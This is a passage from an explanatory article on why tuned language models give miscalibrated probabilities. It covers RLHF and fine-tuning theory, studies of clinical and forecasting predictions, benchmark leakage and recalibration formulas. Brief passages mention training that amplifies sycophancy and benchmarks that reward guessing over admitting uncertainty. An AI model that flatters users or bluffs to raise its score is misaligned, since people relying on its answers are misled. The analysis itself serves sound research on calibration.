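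So tuning can shift a model's probabilities, and on the evidence of the exam and census studies it often pushes them towards 0 and 1. A standard piece of theory shows how training with rewards could do both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. (In practice this is usually a model that has already had some fine-tuning, but "base model" will do here.) For one prompt, with $R(y)$ for the reward of response $y$, $\pi_0$ for the base model's probabilities and $\pi$ for the new ones, training aims to maximise

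$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof of the solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one takes the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, and sets it to zero:

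$$R(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing the result for answer A by the result for answer B removes everything the two have in common:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(R(A)-R(B))/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference between their rewards. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is 2.7, which raises a 50% chance of A to 73%. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that the model that best meets this objective puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so a better training algorithm would not prevent this. When two answers get the same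 reward, their odds stay as they were in the base model.

What this does to calibration depends on how the reward gap varies from case to case. Suppose the base model's scores are right, and write $\ell_0$ for their log-odds and $\ell$ for the log-odds after training. If "yes" earns a fixed amount $g$ more than "no" in every case, then

$$\ell=\ell_0+\frac{g}{\beta},$$

which is a pure scale error with a calibration intercept of $-g/\beta$. If the gap instead grows in proportion to the base model's own log-odds, so that the answer it already favours earns more, then

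$$\ell=\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\ell_0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gap grows. The scores become steeper, and the calibration slope falls to $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$, which is overconfidence. The table applies a constant gap that triples the odds, a growing gap that squares them, and both together:

| Right score | After a constant gap | After a growing gap | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
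| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The constant gap reproduces judge B from the opening section, and the growing gap reproduces judge A. Neither gap changes the order of the cases, so the AUC stays the same. This fits the finding that tuned models often rank people about as well as their base versions do.

The formula describes what training would produce if it fully succeeded. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the algorithms developers use only approximate this objective. Developers also train mostly on ordinary requests, so any effect on answers to a question about a stranger's income would be a side effect.

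### Why the gap might grow with belief

There are several reasons to expect a reward to favour the answer to which the base model already gives the highest probability. The best documented is that people like familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models the reward as true quality plus $\alpha$ times the log of the base model's probability for the response, which leads directly to the steepening formula above. To estimate $\alpha$, the paper uses 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response in a pair more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another.

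Raters do prefer typical text, but whether this preference affects risk scores is untested. The estimates of this preference come from the average probability per word of whole responses, and their size depends on the rating scale, so they cannot be used in the formula to calculate a calibration slope for a yes-or-no question.

Steepening can occur even if the raters have no such bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, for a prompt with two answers, the trained model's probability for each is proportional to the base model's probability times the share of people who prefer that answer. If the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.75 and 75% of people prefer it, the trained model should presumably also give it 0.75. Instead, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, which gives 0.90. The paper calls the extreme form "preference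 collapse", in which the probability of minority answers falls almost to zero. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes tuned models' overconfidence to this collapse.

Rewards for correct answers have a similar effect. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the outcome has a 60% chance of occurring. Answering "yes" earns 0.6 points on average and "no" earns 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this gap of 0.2 turns a correct score of 0.60 into 0.92. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the reward. The best strategy is always to give the likelier answer, and a probability that reflects this strategy no longer reflects the chance of the outcome. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises benchmarks on similar grounds. Most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing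 can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Researchers have tested this link directly, but only on problems with an answer key. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident, and their overconfidence worsened, as they trained on mathematics problems. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds the same deterioration with a popular family of training algorithms and proves that their updates do not optimize for good calibration. The paper's own algorithm, which accounts for the model's uncertainty, improved both accuracy and calibration in tests with two Qwen mathematics models.

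The theory may also explain why tuned models in the census study were less overconfident when they stated a number. Zhang and colleagues found that a model asked to name a US state answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for several states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. They argue that tuning concentrates probability on the most likely response. If the possible responses are "yes" and "no", the token probability becomes extreme. If they are numbers, the model tends to give its most likely number, which can be a moderate one such as 0.35. That would also explain why stated probabilities cluster at a few values. This reading of the census results is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test risk scores.

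### Why there might be a constant gap

There is less evidence for a constant reward gap between "yes" and "no". Reward models respond to some features that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such preferences to patterns in the training data, and reduces them by adding examples in which the response with the feature is the worse one. A preference for agreement could arise in the same way. According to a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a behaviour more common whenever it correlates with higher (exponentiated) rewards among the base model's responses. Training could therefore favour "yes" if helpful responses happened to contain it more often, even if raters didn't like the word itself. But neither paper measures rewards for answers to yes-or-no questions about risk.

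Training could also introduce a constant without rewarding it. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF, depends only on how much the preferred response in each pair has gained on the other, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. *ECHO* (2026) found such a shared shift inside models from 17 families. In bad cases, it raised a single token above all the others and the model's text collapsed, although the model could still distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. A milder shift that raised one answer letter or the word "yes" would leave the ranking of cases intact but put every score on the wrong scale. This is a conjecture, since the paper did not cover risk scores.

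### Learning from single examples

Rewards aren't the only suspect, since supervised fine-tuning alone worsened calibration in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The training objective itself is not to blame. It penalises the model by $-\ln r$ when the outcome occurs and by $-\ln(1-r)$ when it does not. If the outcome occurs in a share $f$ of identical cases, the average penalty is

$$-f\ln r-(1-f)\ln(1-r),$$

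which is lowest at $r=f$. A model that sees many similar cases with different endings, as a base model does in its enormous training text, therefore learns the right frequency. Fine-tuning data usually show one response per prompt, so $f$ is 1 and the penalty keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

Huang and colleagues offer a more abstract explanation, citing a theorem that puts an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The limit loosens as a model's internal features become more alike, and other studies have found that fine-tuning makes them more alike. Fine-tuning could therefore worsen calibration, but it does not have to, because the error can stay the same when the limit loosens.

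Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three datasets with and without label smoothing, which trains a model to give the example's next token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. With label smoothing, the expected calibration error (ECE) on exam questions fell from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral 7B trained on the Tulu3 dataset, and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy hardly changed. Targets of exactly 1 are therefore a cause of overconfidence. They probably don't cause scale error unless most of the examples have the same answer, because they push a model towards whichever answer each example gives and not towards "yes" in general.

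Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that such models are less able to concentrate their probability on one token, so they have less overconfidence to remove. This may be one reason tuning affects models so differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's responses either too uniform or too varied, depending on both the model and the dataset.

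### A rough test on the census scores

The reward gap between two answers can also be inferred from the model's probabilities, since *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes it as $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds. Anyone with both versions of a model could therefore plot each case's log-odds after tuning against its log-odds before. A line of slope 1 shifted up or down would suggest a constant reward gap, and a steeper line would suggest a gap that grows with the original log-odds.

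Cruz and colleagues did not make this comparison, but the mean scores from their test of Mixtral 8x7B with two to ten facts allow a crude version. Suppose that tuning multiplied every log-odds by 12 and added 4.4, and that the base model's log-odds followed a bell curve. The tuned means would then have been:

| Facts given | Base mean | Tuned mean, predicted | Tuned mean, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
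| 2 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

For this model and task, tuning seems to have multiplied the log-odds by a factor greater than one and added a positive constant. With both numbers chosen to fit, this reproduces the changes in the scores fairly well. The fitted values imply that tuning pushed scores away from a point near 0.41. The base model's averages all lay just below that point, so a change of 0.03 in the base mean could become a change of more than 0.2 after tuning. The multiplier alone would not be enough, because it would push scores away from 0.5 and put the tuned mean with two facts below 0.01.

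The fit is loose and gives spreads that are too small at every step. It also can't show that rewards caused the change, because fine-tuning on examples could have produced the same line. Not all of the stretching was harmful, since with ten facts the base model's scores were much too close together.

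## Patients and real-world events

Chatbots usually answer questions about a patient or a future event with a stated probability. Researchers have compared these probabilities with the actual outcomes for hospital patients and forecasting questions. The studies tested only instruction-tuned models, without their base versions, so they show how good the probabilities are but not how tuning affected them.

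### Two studies of brain haemorrhage

When an aneurysm bursts in the brain, some patients lose the blood supply to part of the brain several days later. This complication is called delayed cerebral ischaemia. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking could predict it in 201 intensive care patients at a Turkish hospital. Sixty of them developed it, a base rate of 30%. For each prediction, the researchers opened a new chat, entered the patient's data in Turkish and asked for a risk between 0 and 100%. They did this three times per patient, adding later test results each time:

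| Data given | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

With all the data, the model slightly overpredicted risk and showed little overconfidence. An intercept of −0.35 means the odds it gave were about 1.4 times too high, so a stated risk of 40% corresponds to an actual risk of about 32%. The model ranked patients about as well as two experienced intensive care specialists, whose AUCs were between 0.71 and 0.76.

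Sixty cases are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the last slope runs from 0.59 to 1.35, which is consistent with either clear overconfidence or clear underconfidence. The interval for the last intercept, from −0.68 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

The true overprediction may also be larger. Sixteen patients already had signs of the complication by day 5, so their last prediction partly described what had already happened. Ay and colleagues recalculated the AUC without these patients, and it fell to 0.71, but they did not recalculate the calibration. Since all 16 had the complication, their scores cannot have been too high, and leaving them out would increase the average overprediction.

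The sample excludes 13 people who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, as well as 15 whose outcome a panel of doctors could not determine. The base rate ranges from 28% to 35% depending on how those 15 are counted, and that range is almost as wide as the model's error at a stated risk of 40%.

The model also gave a confidence level for each risk estimate, but this barely differed between predictions that turned out right (about 74% on average) and those that turned out wrong (73%). The risk estimates were quite stable, differing by 3.9 points on average when the researchers repeated the question.

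A second study found much larger errors in patients with bleeding inside the brain tissue. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan, of whom 86 (20%) died in hospital. They tried four prompts. Two included examples of earlier patients, and two told the model to reason step by step. The paper reports how many deaths and survivals the model classified correctly at different cut-offs, from which one can work out the last three columns:

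| Prompt | AUC | Patients with a score of 0.5 or more | Share of these who died | Mean score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87 | 54% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Examples | 0.86 | 69% | 28% | 0.47 |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.86 | 44% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.87 | 46% | 39% | 0.36 |

Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, and they caution that their results are not direct evidence of miscalibration. But the scores were almost certainly miscalibrated, because their mean was at least 0.30 under every prompt, while the death rate was 0.20. Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap, since fewer than half of the patients with scores of 0.5 or more died.

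For the plain prompt, the two cut-offs in the paper divide the patients into three groups:

| Score | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 to 0.85 | 88 | 20% |
| 0.86 or more | 149 | 44% |

Scores in the upper two groups were far above the death rates. Scores in the lowest group probably were too, since they would have to average 1.5% or less to avoid overprediction. This is the pattern of a scale error, although three groups are too few to rule out some overconfidence.

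The prompt had a large effect on the level of the scores and almost none on the ranking. The examples may have raised the scores because they were all patients who had died. Two other features could have affected the results for every prompt. The researchers submitted all 435 patients in one batch, and they asked for a number between 0 and 1 for the "relative" likelihood of death. It would be reasonable to interpret this as a request to spread the patients over the whole scale. The Turkish researchers asked for a probability, one patient at a time, and got much better numbers, but they also used a different model and predicted a different outcome, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

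### Hospital records and missing tests

A poor Brier score can also conceal overprediction. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. One task was to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict whether an emergency patient at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The language models saw 1,500 records from each hospital and gave a prediction and its likelihood:

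| Model | Discharge: AUC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.384 | 0.52 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.251 | 0.60 | 0.219 |
| Decision trees | 0.85 | 0.134 | 0.89 | 0.042 |

In predicting discharge, GPT-4 did no better than a constant probability of 50%, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25, and GPT-3.5 did much worse. In predicting intensive care, GPT-3.5 seems to beat GPT-4 easily, even though its ranking of patients was close to chance. Giving every patient a low probability would produce this result if intensive care was rare.

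The Brier scores make it possible to estimate how rare it was. If a model's scores have nothing to do with the outcome, then

$$\text{Brier}=\bar y(1-\bar y)+\operatorname{Var}(r)+(\bar r-\bar y)^2 ,$$

so the Brier score cannot be lower than $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.52 nearly meets this condition, and its Brier score of 0.060 therefore implies a base rate of about 6% at most. Even if GPT-4 gave every patient who went to intensive care a risk of zero, those patients would add only about 0.06 to its Brier score. The remaining 0.16 must come from patients who did not go, for whom the squared error is $r^2$. Since $r$ is never smaller than $r^2$, GPT-4's mean score must have been at least about 0.16, more than twice the base rate.

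Brown and colleagues describe both GPT models as heavily miscalibrated. Adding five similar patients with known outcomes to the prompt reduced GPT-4's Brier score on the intensive care task to 0.152, but raised GPT-3.5's on both tasks. The records showed missing numbers as −1 and missing categories as question marks, which may have made the predictions worse.

How a model interprets missing data can shift the level of its scores. In a hospital, the absence of a test result is often informative, because doctors order some tests only when they suspect something serious. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked models for the risk of death of 500 coronary care patients and averaged five answers for each. They first marked the missing tests as "Not measured". They then added one of two instructions: to consider why the results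 were missing, or to treat their absence as a sign that the doctors thought the patient was stable. The ECEs were:

| Model | No instruction | Consider why | Treat as a good sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

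The instruction to consider why results were missing raised the estimated risks in the larger Qwen models, which seem to have treated a missing result as a sign of higher risk. It lowered the estimates in the smaller models, according to the paper's text, though a figure caption mentions only "varied shifts".

The results suggest that the models' risk estimates were too high before the instruction, although the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Telling the models to treat missing tests as a good sign should lower their estimates, and it reduced the ECE of all six. The smallest model's ECE of 0.54 is also too large to be explained by overconfidence or underconfidence alone. But the instruction is only right where doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem healthier. If a person types half of a blood test into a chatbot, the missing half isn't evidence about their health, and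 the same instruction could produce false reassurance.

Kobayashi and colleagues also added randomly chosen real patients with known outcomes to the prompt, which gave the models a rough idea of the death rate. With 20 examples, the ECE of the 8B model rose from 0.33 to 0.41 and that of the 14B model from 0.26 to 0.33. With 50 examples, both returned to about their starting values. The largest penalties came from severely ill patients who survived, whom the models now rated as almost certain to die. The models seem to have learned from the examples what dying patients look like, but not how many similar patients survive.

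The study's benchmark, a logistic regression trained on 2,699 patients, is questionable. Its ECE was 0.28, about the same as that of the better language models. Logistic regression normally reproduces the average risk in its training data, so either the researchers gave deaths extra weight or the test patients differed from the rest. The comparisons between prompts don't depend on this benchmark.

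### Forecasts that lean towards "yes"

Forecasting questions cover many subjects, but each is about whether something will happen by a given date. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 of these questions to three models from 2024. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question and its background, and was told to reply with only a number for its "best probability estimate that this event will happen".

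| Model | Signed calibration error | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.115 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.079 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.149 | 0.182 |

All three models overpredicted, giving "yes" a probability that was 7 to 14 points too high on average. Events to which they gave about 50% happened less than half the time. Spiro describes the models as overconfident in the middle of the range, but a forecast of 50% can't be overconfident, because it favours neither answer.

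The signed errors are almost as large as the ECEs, so the scores were too high at almost every level where the models made many forecasts. (GPT-4o's signed error is slightly larger than its ECE, which is impossible if both come from the same averages, so the calculations must have differed a little.)

One possible explanation is a bias towards "yes", which Spiro could not test for because each question appeared in only one direction. Another is that the models had little relevant information and hedged towards 50% on questions that mostly resolved "no". If 35% of the answers are "yes", a forecaster who always says 50% has a signed error of +0.15 without any bias towards "yes". Spiro does not report the share of "yes" answers, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

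At high scores, by contrast, hedging should produce negative gaps, because a forecaster who hedges gives likely events too low a probability. The figures allow for almost no such gaps, so either the models did not hedge much on likely events or they rarely gave high probabilities.

The error varied by subject, averaging 25 points across the three models for technology questions but only 7 for geopolitics. The Metaculus community had almost the same errors on these two subjects before ChatGPT appeared. Spiro suggests that the models inherited people's biases from their training text. The models' errors correlate closely with the community's across subjects (0.87), but there were only five subjects, and the technology figures come from just 24 questions.

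### How similar are the models' errors?

Spiro concludes that averaging the forecasts of different models would achieve little, because their errors are too strongly correlated to cancel out much. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and compares the average correlation between their errors, 0.77, with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% has a negative error, and when it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than zero has a positive one. Suppose two models pick their forecasts $p$ at random between 0 and 1, without looking at the question, and half the events happen. The correlation between their errors is then

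$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)+\operatorname{Var}(p)}=\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=0.75 .$$

So random numbers would produce almost the same correlation as the three models did. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. If the models still tended to give high scores to the same questions within each group, the outcomes alone would not explain the correlation.

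The signed errors are better evidence that averaging would not help much. All three are positive, so the average of the three forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. Averaging can reduce random errors, but it cannot remove a scale error that the models share.

### Questions written from published results

Other models vary in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. A typical question was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens pain relief without further side effects. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes", most of the others favoured "no", and DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. For results that came after each model's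 training data ended, accuracy was between 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

Wu and colleagues call all six models overconfident on these questions, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. At an accuracy of about 50%, almost any stated confidence is too high, so a model will look overconfident whether it leans towards "yes" or "no". Two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well calibrated when they instead had to choose which of several techniques would lead to an advance, with ECEs of 0.03 and 0.02.

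The leanings are hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the questions. They turned published results into questions with the answer "yes", then altered the claims to create questions with the answer "no". The set has 2,755 original questions and 3,656 altered ones, so 57% of the answers are "no". This share depends on how many questions of each kind passed the checks, not on how often research succeeds.

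A sensible forecaster could do badly on such a test. Judged in advance, a very specific finding is unlikely to be published by a given month. GPT-5.4 used this argument when it answered "no" to the opioid question, but the paper had appeared. A model that reasoned this way every time would seem to underpredict, only because the researchers had started from published papers.

The questions were answerable, however. In a separate test on 100 advances in AI, people given the same background material as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. Many of the events had already happened when the people took part. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

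The direction of error also depended on the form of the question. When asked when an advance would appear, every model gave dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 to 26 months. That should make a model too sceptical about advances "by December 2025", yet GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards "yes" on questions of that form. A general belief that science is fast or slow therefore can't fully explain their errors.

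### Hindsight in the question sets

Waiting for events takes months or years, so researchers often test models on past questions and try to keep later information out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is difficult. Some of the problems it describes affect calibration directly.

The choice of questions for a dataset can reveal their answers. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can have resolved by 2024 only if the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that a model could work out the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, this way. Such early resolutions add "yes" answers to a dataset, so if the Metaculus sample includes some, they would have made the three models' overprediction look smaller than it was.

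Questions written from news reports after the events have a related problem, since the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked in advance. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly specific, and even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

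A model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to predict. The official training cutoff for one version of GPT-4o was October 2023, but when a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. This might have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit. Search tools can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

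Leaked answers can hide overconfidence. If a model learned the outcome in training, a probability of 0.99 is justified, but mixing such questions with real forecasts makes extreme probabilities seem more justified than they are. Spiro tried to remove the leaks by dropping the 27% of questions on which all three models were right with a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. This filter also removes easy questions that the models forecast correctly without a leak, so it understates their ability. On the remaining 414 questions, Gemini's Brier score was 0.248, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Its real forecasting ability probably lay between its results on the full and filtered sets.

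Even without leaks, hundreds of questions may provide only a few independent tests. In 2023, many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A model that treated one candidate's victory as certain would have scored very well or very badly on all of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model at the top of a ranking may be there because of such a bet. In a calibration test, a lucky bet would make an overconfident model look well calibrated.

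Scoring can also encourage hedging. When software decides how questions resolved, 1% to 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, according to an earlier study that Paleka and colleagues cite. If 5% are wrong, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected score by saying 95%. Forecasts slightly too close to 50% may therefore be a response to the scoring, and a good overall score does not rule out hedging or scale error.

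Finally, a question set may cover a narrow range of subjects. Half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark, came from a database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. The differences between subjects in the Metaculus data suggest that a model whose scale is right for conflicts can still be wrong for company profits.

### Estimates from detailed data

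Models can get the scale right when the prompt contains enough information about it. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked models to estimate how often AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) succeed at hacking challenges. The success rates came from three published benchmarks, each covering 10 to 23 agents. For each estimate, they hid one success rate and showed the model the rest, along with descriptions of the agents and tasks. They averaged the estimates of five simulated experts, all played by the same model.

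| Benchmark | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error if one guesses the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

The ECEs were between 1.6 and 4.1 points, far lower than in most of the patient and forecasting studies. Memorization could explain part of the low error on Cybench, since an early version of that benchmark came out before both models' training data ended. The other two benchmarks came out later, and the errors on them were similar.

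Here the model estimates a rate rather than the chance of a single event such as a death or an election result, and the other agents' rates show roughly where the answer should lie. The model mainly has to judge whether the missing agent is better or worse than the ones listed. This judgement failed when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks but left the numbers. The correlation between estimates and true rates within a type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and became negative on the other two. Negative values are expected if the model guesses near the mean of the remaining agents, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that mean and leaving out a weak one raises it.

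The models therefore got the general level from the numbers and the ranking from what they knew about the agents. Every version of the test included the numbers, so it can't show how far off the level would have been without them. On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest from the true rates when the missing agent had done better than every agent in the list.

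## Correcting the scale

A user can often correct a model's scores without changing the model, by applying a formula to each score. The right formula depends on the error. Most corrections require some labelled cases (cases with known outcomes), but one correction requires only the base rate.

### Corrections fitted to known outcomes

Temperature scaling, the most common correction in machine learning, divides all the log-odds by the same number $T$, the temperature. With $r'$ for the corrected score,

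$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac1T\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns judge A's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 from the opening section into the 0.75 and 0.25 they should be. But a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature, and no other score can cross 0.5. If a model gives every patient a risk above 0.5 and only a tenth of them have the disease, the best temperature can only lower the scores towards 0.5.

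Temperature scaling does not help judge B, which overpredicts. The method adjusts only confidence, and judge B's confidence already matches how often its favoured answers are right. The best temperature is therefore 1, which leaves the scores at 0.9 and 0.1, although both are too high.

Platt scaling adds a constant:

$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

This line also defines the calibration intercept and slope, but here the analyst uses it to change the scores instead of describing them, and chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the known outcomes most probable. For judge C, which makes both errors, $a = -\ln 3$ and $b = 0.5$, and the corrected scores are right at every level.

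Isotonic regression replaces the line with the best-fitting curve that never falls. Suppose four groups of ten cases, ordered from lowest score to highest, contain 1, 3, 2 and 6 cases with the outcome. The frequency drops from 30% in the second group to 20% in the third, so the method merges them and gives both a score of 0.25. The method can follow a rising curve of any shape, but each step depends only on the cases in it, so it needs more labelled cases than Platt scaling.

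| Correction | New log-odds, if the old log-odds are $x$ | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | $x+c$ | Scale error |
| Temperature scaling | $x/T$ | Overconfidence |
| Platt scaling | $a+bx$ | Both |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never falls | Both, including irregular shapes |

None of these corrections makes a model better at telling cases apart, because they keep the cases in order. (Isotonic regression creates ties, which can change the AUC slightly, and a negative Platt slope would reverse a ranking that was worse than chance.)

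Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, compared such corrections on five tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Before any correction, the small Llama model they tested was right more often than if it had always chosen the most common category, but on four of the five tasks its probabilities were worse than giving each category its overall frequency. Temperature scaling often helped little. Adding a constant for each category worked much better, and sometimes came close to fine-tuning the model on the same examples. One would expect this if the model favoured some categories regardless of the text, which is the equivalent of a scale error when there are more than two answers.

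### When only the base rate is known

A hospital may know how many of its patients die without having the records to match deaths to scores. The base rate alone can then correct a scale error. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a case are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio $L$, which is how much more common the case's description is among cases with the outcome than among cases without it. If the model interprets the description correctly but assumes a base rate of $\bar y_0$, its score satisfies

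$$\frac{r}{1-r}=L\cdot\frac{\bar y_0}{1-\bar y_0}.$$

The right score has the same $L$ but the true base rate $\bar y$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $L$:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\bar y/(1-\bar y)}{\bar y_0/(1-\bar y_0)} .$$

For example, a score might be 0.60 when the assumed base rate is 0.5 and the true one is 0.1. The odds are then 1.5 for the score, 1 for the assumed base rate and 1/9 for the true one. Multiplying the score's odds by the true base-rate odds and dividing by the assumed ones gives corrected odds of 1.5/9, or about 0.17, which is a probability of about 0.14.

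The formula works only if cases with the outcome look the same in both populations, and so do cases without it. This is roughly true of a flu test in winter and summer, if more people have flu in winter but their symptoms are the same. It is not true of the two lung cancer trials from the opening section. The second trial had about twice the cancer rate because it admitted heavier smokers, so even its participants without cancer had smoked more. A good risk formula already gives these people higher scores because it includes their smoking history, so doubling their odds would count their smoking twice.

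Correction is also difficult because the base rate a language model assumes is unknown. If the assumed rate in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the corrected score would be 0.28, twice as high. The mean score is not a safe substitute for the assumed rate. Judge B assumes a rate of 0.5, but its mean score for the tested patients is 0.34 because most of them test negative. Using 0.34 in the formula changes a score of 0.9 to 0.85, when it should be 0.75.

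A better method is to shift all the log-odds by the same constant $c$ until the mean score equals the base rate:

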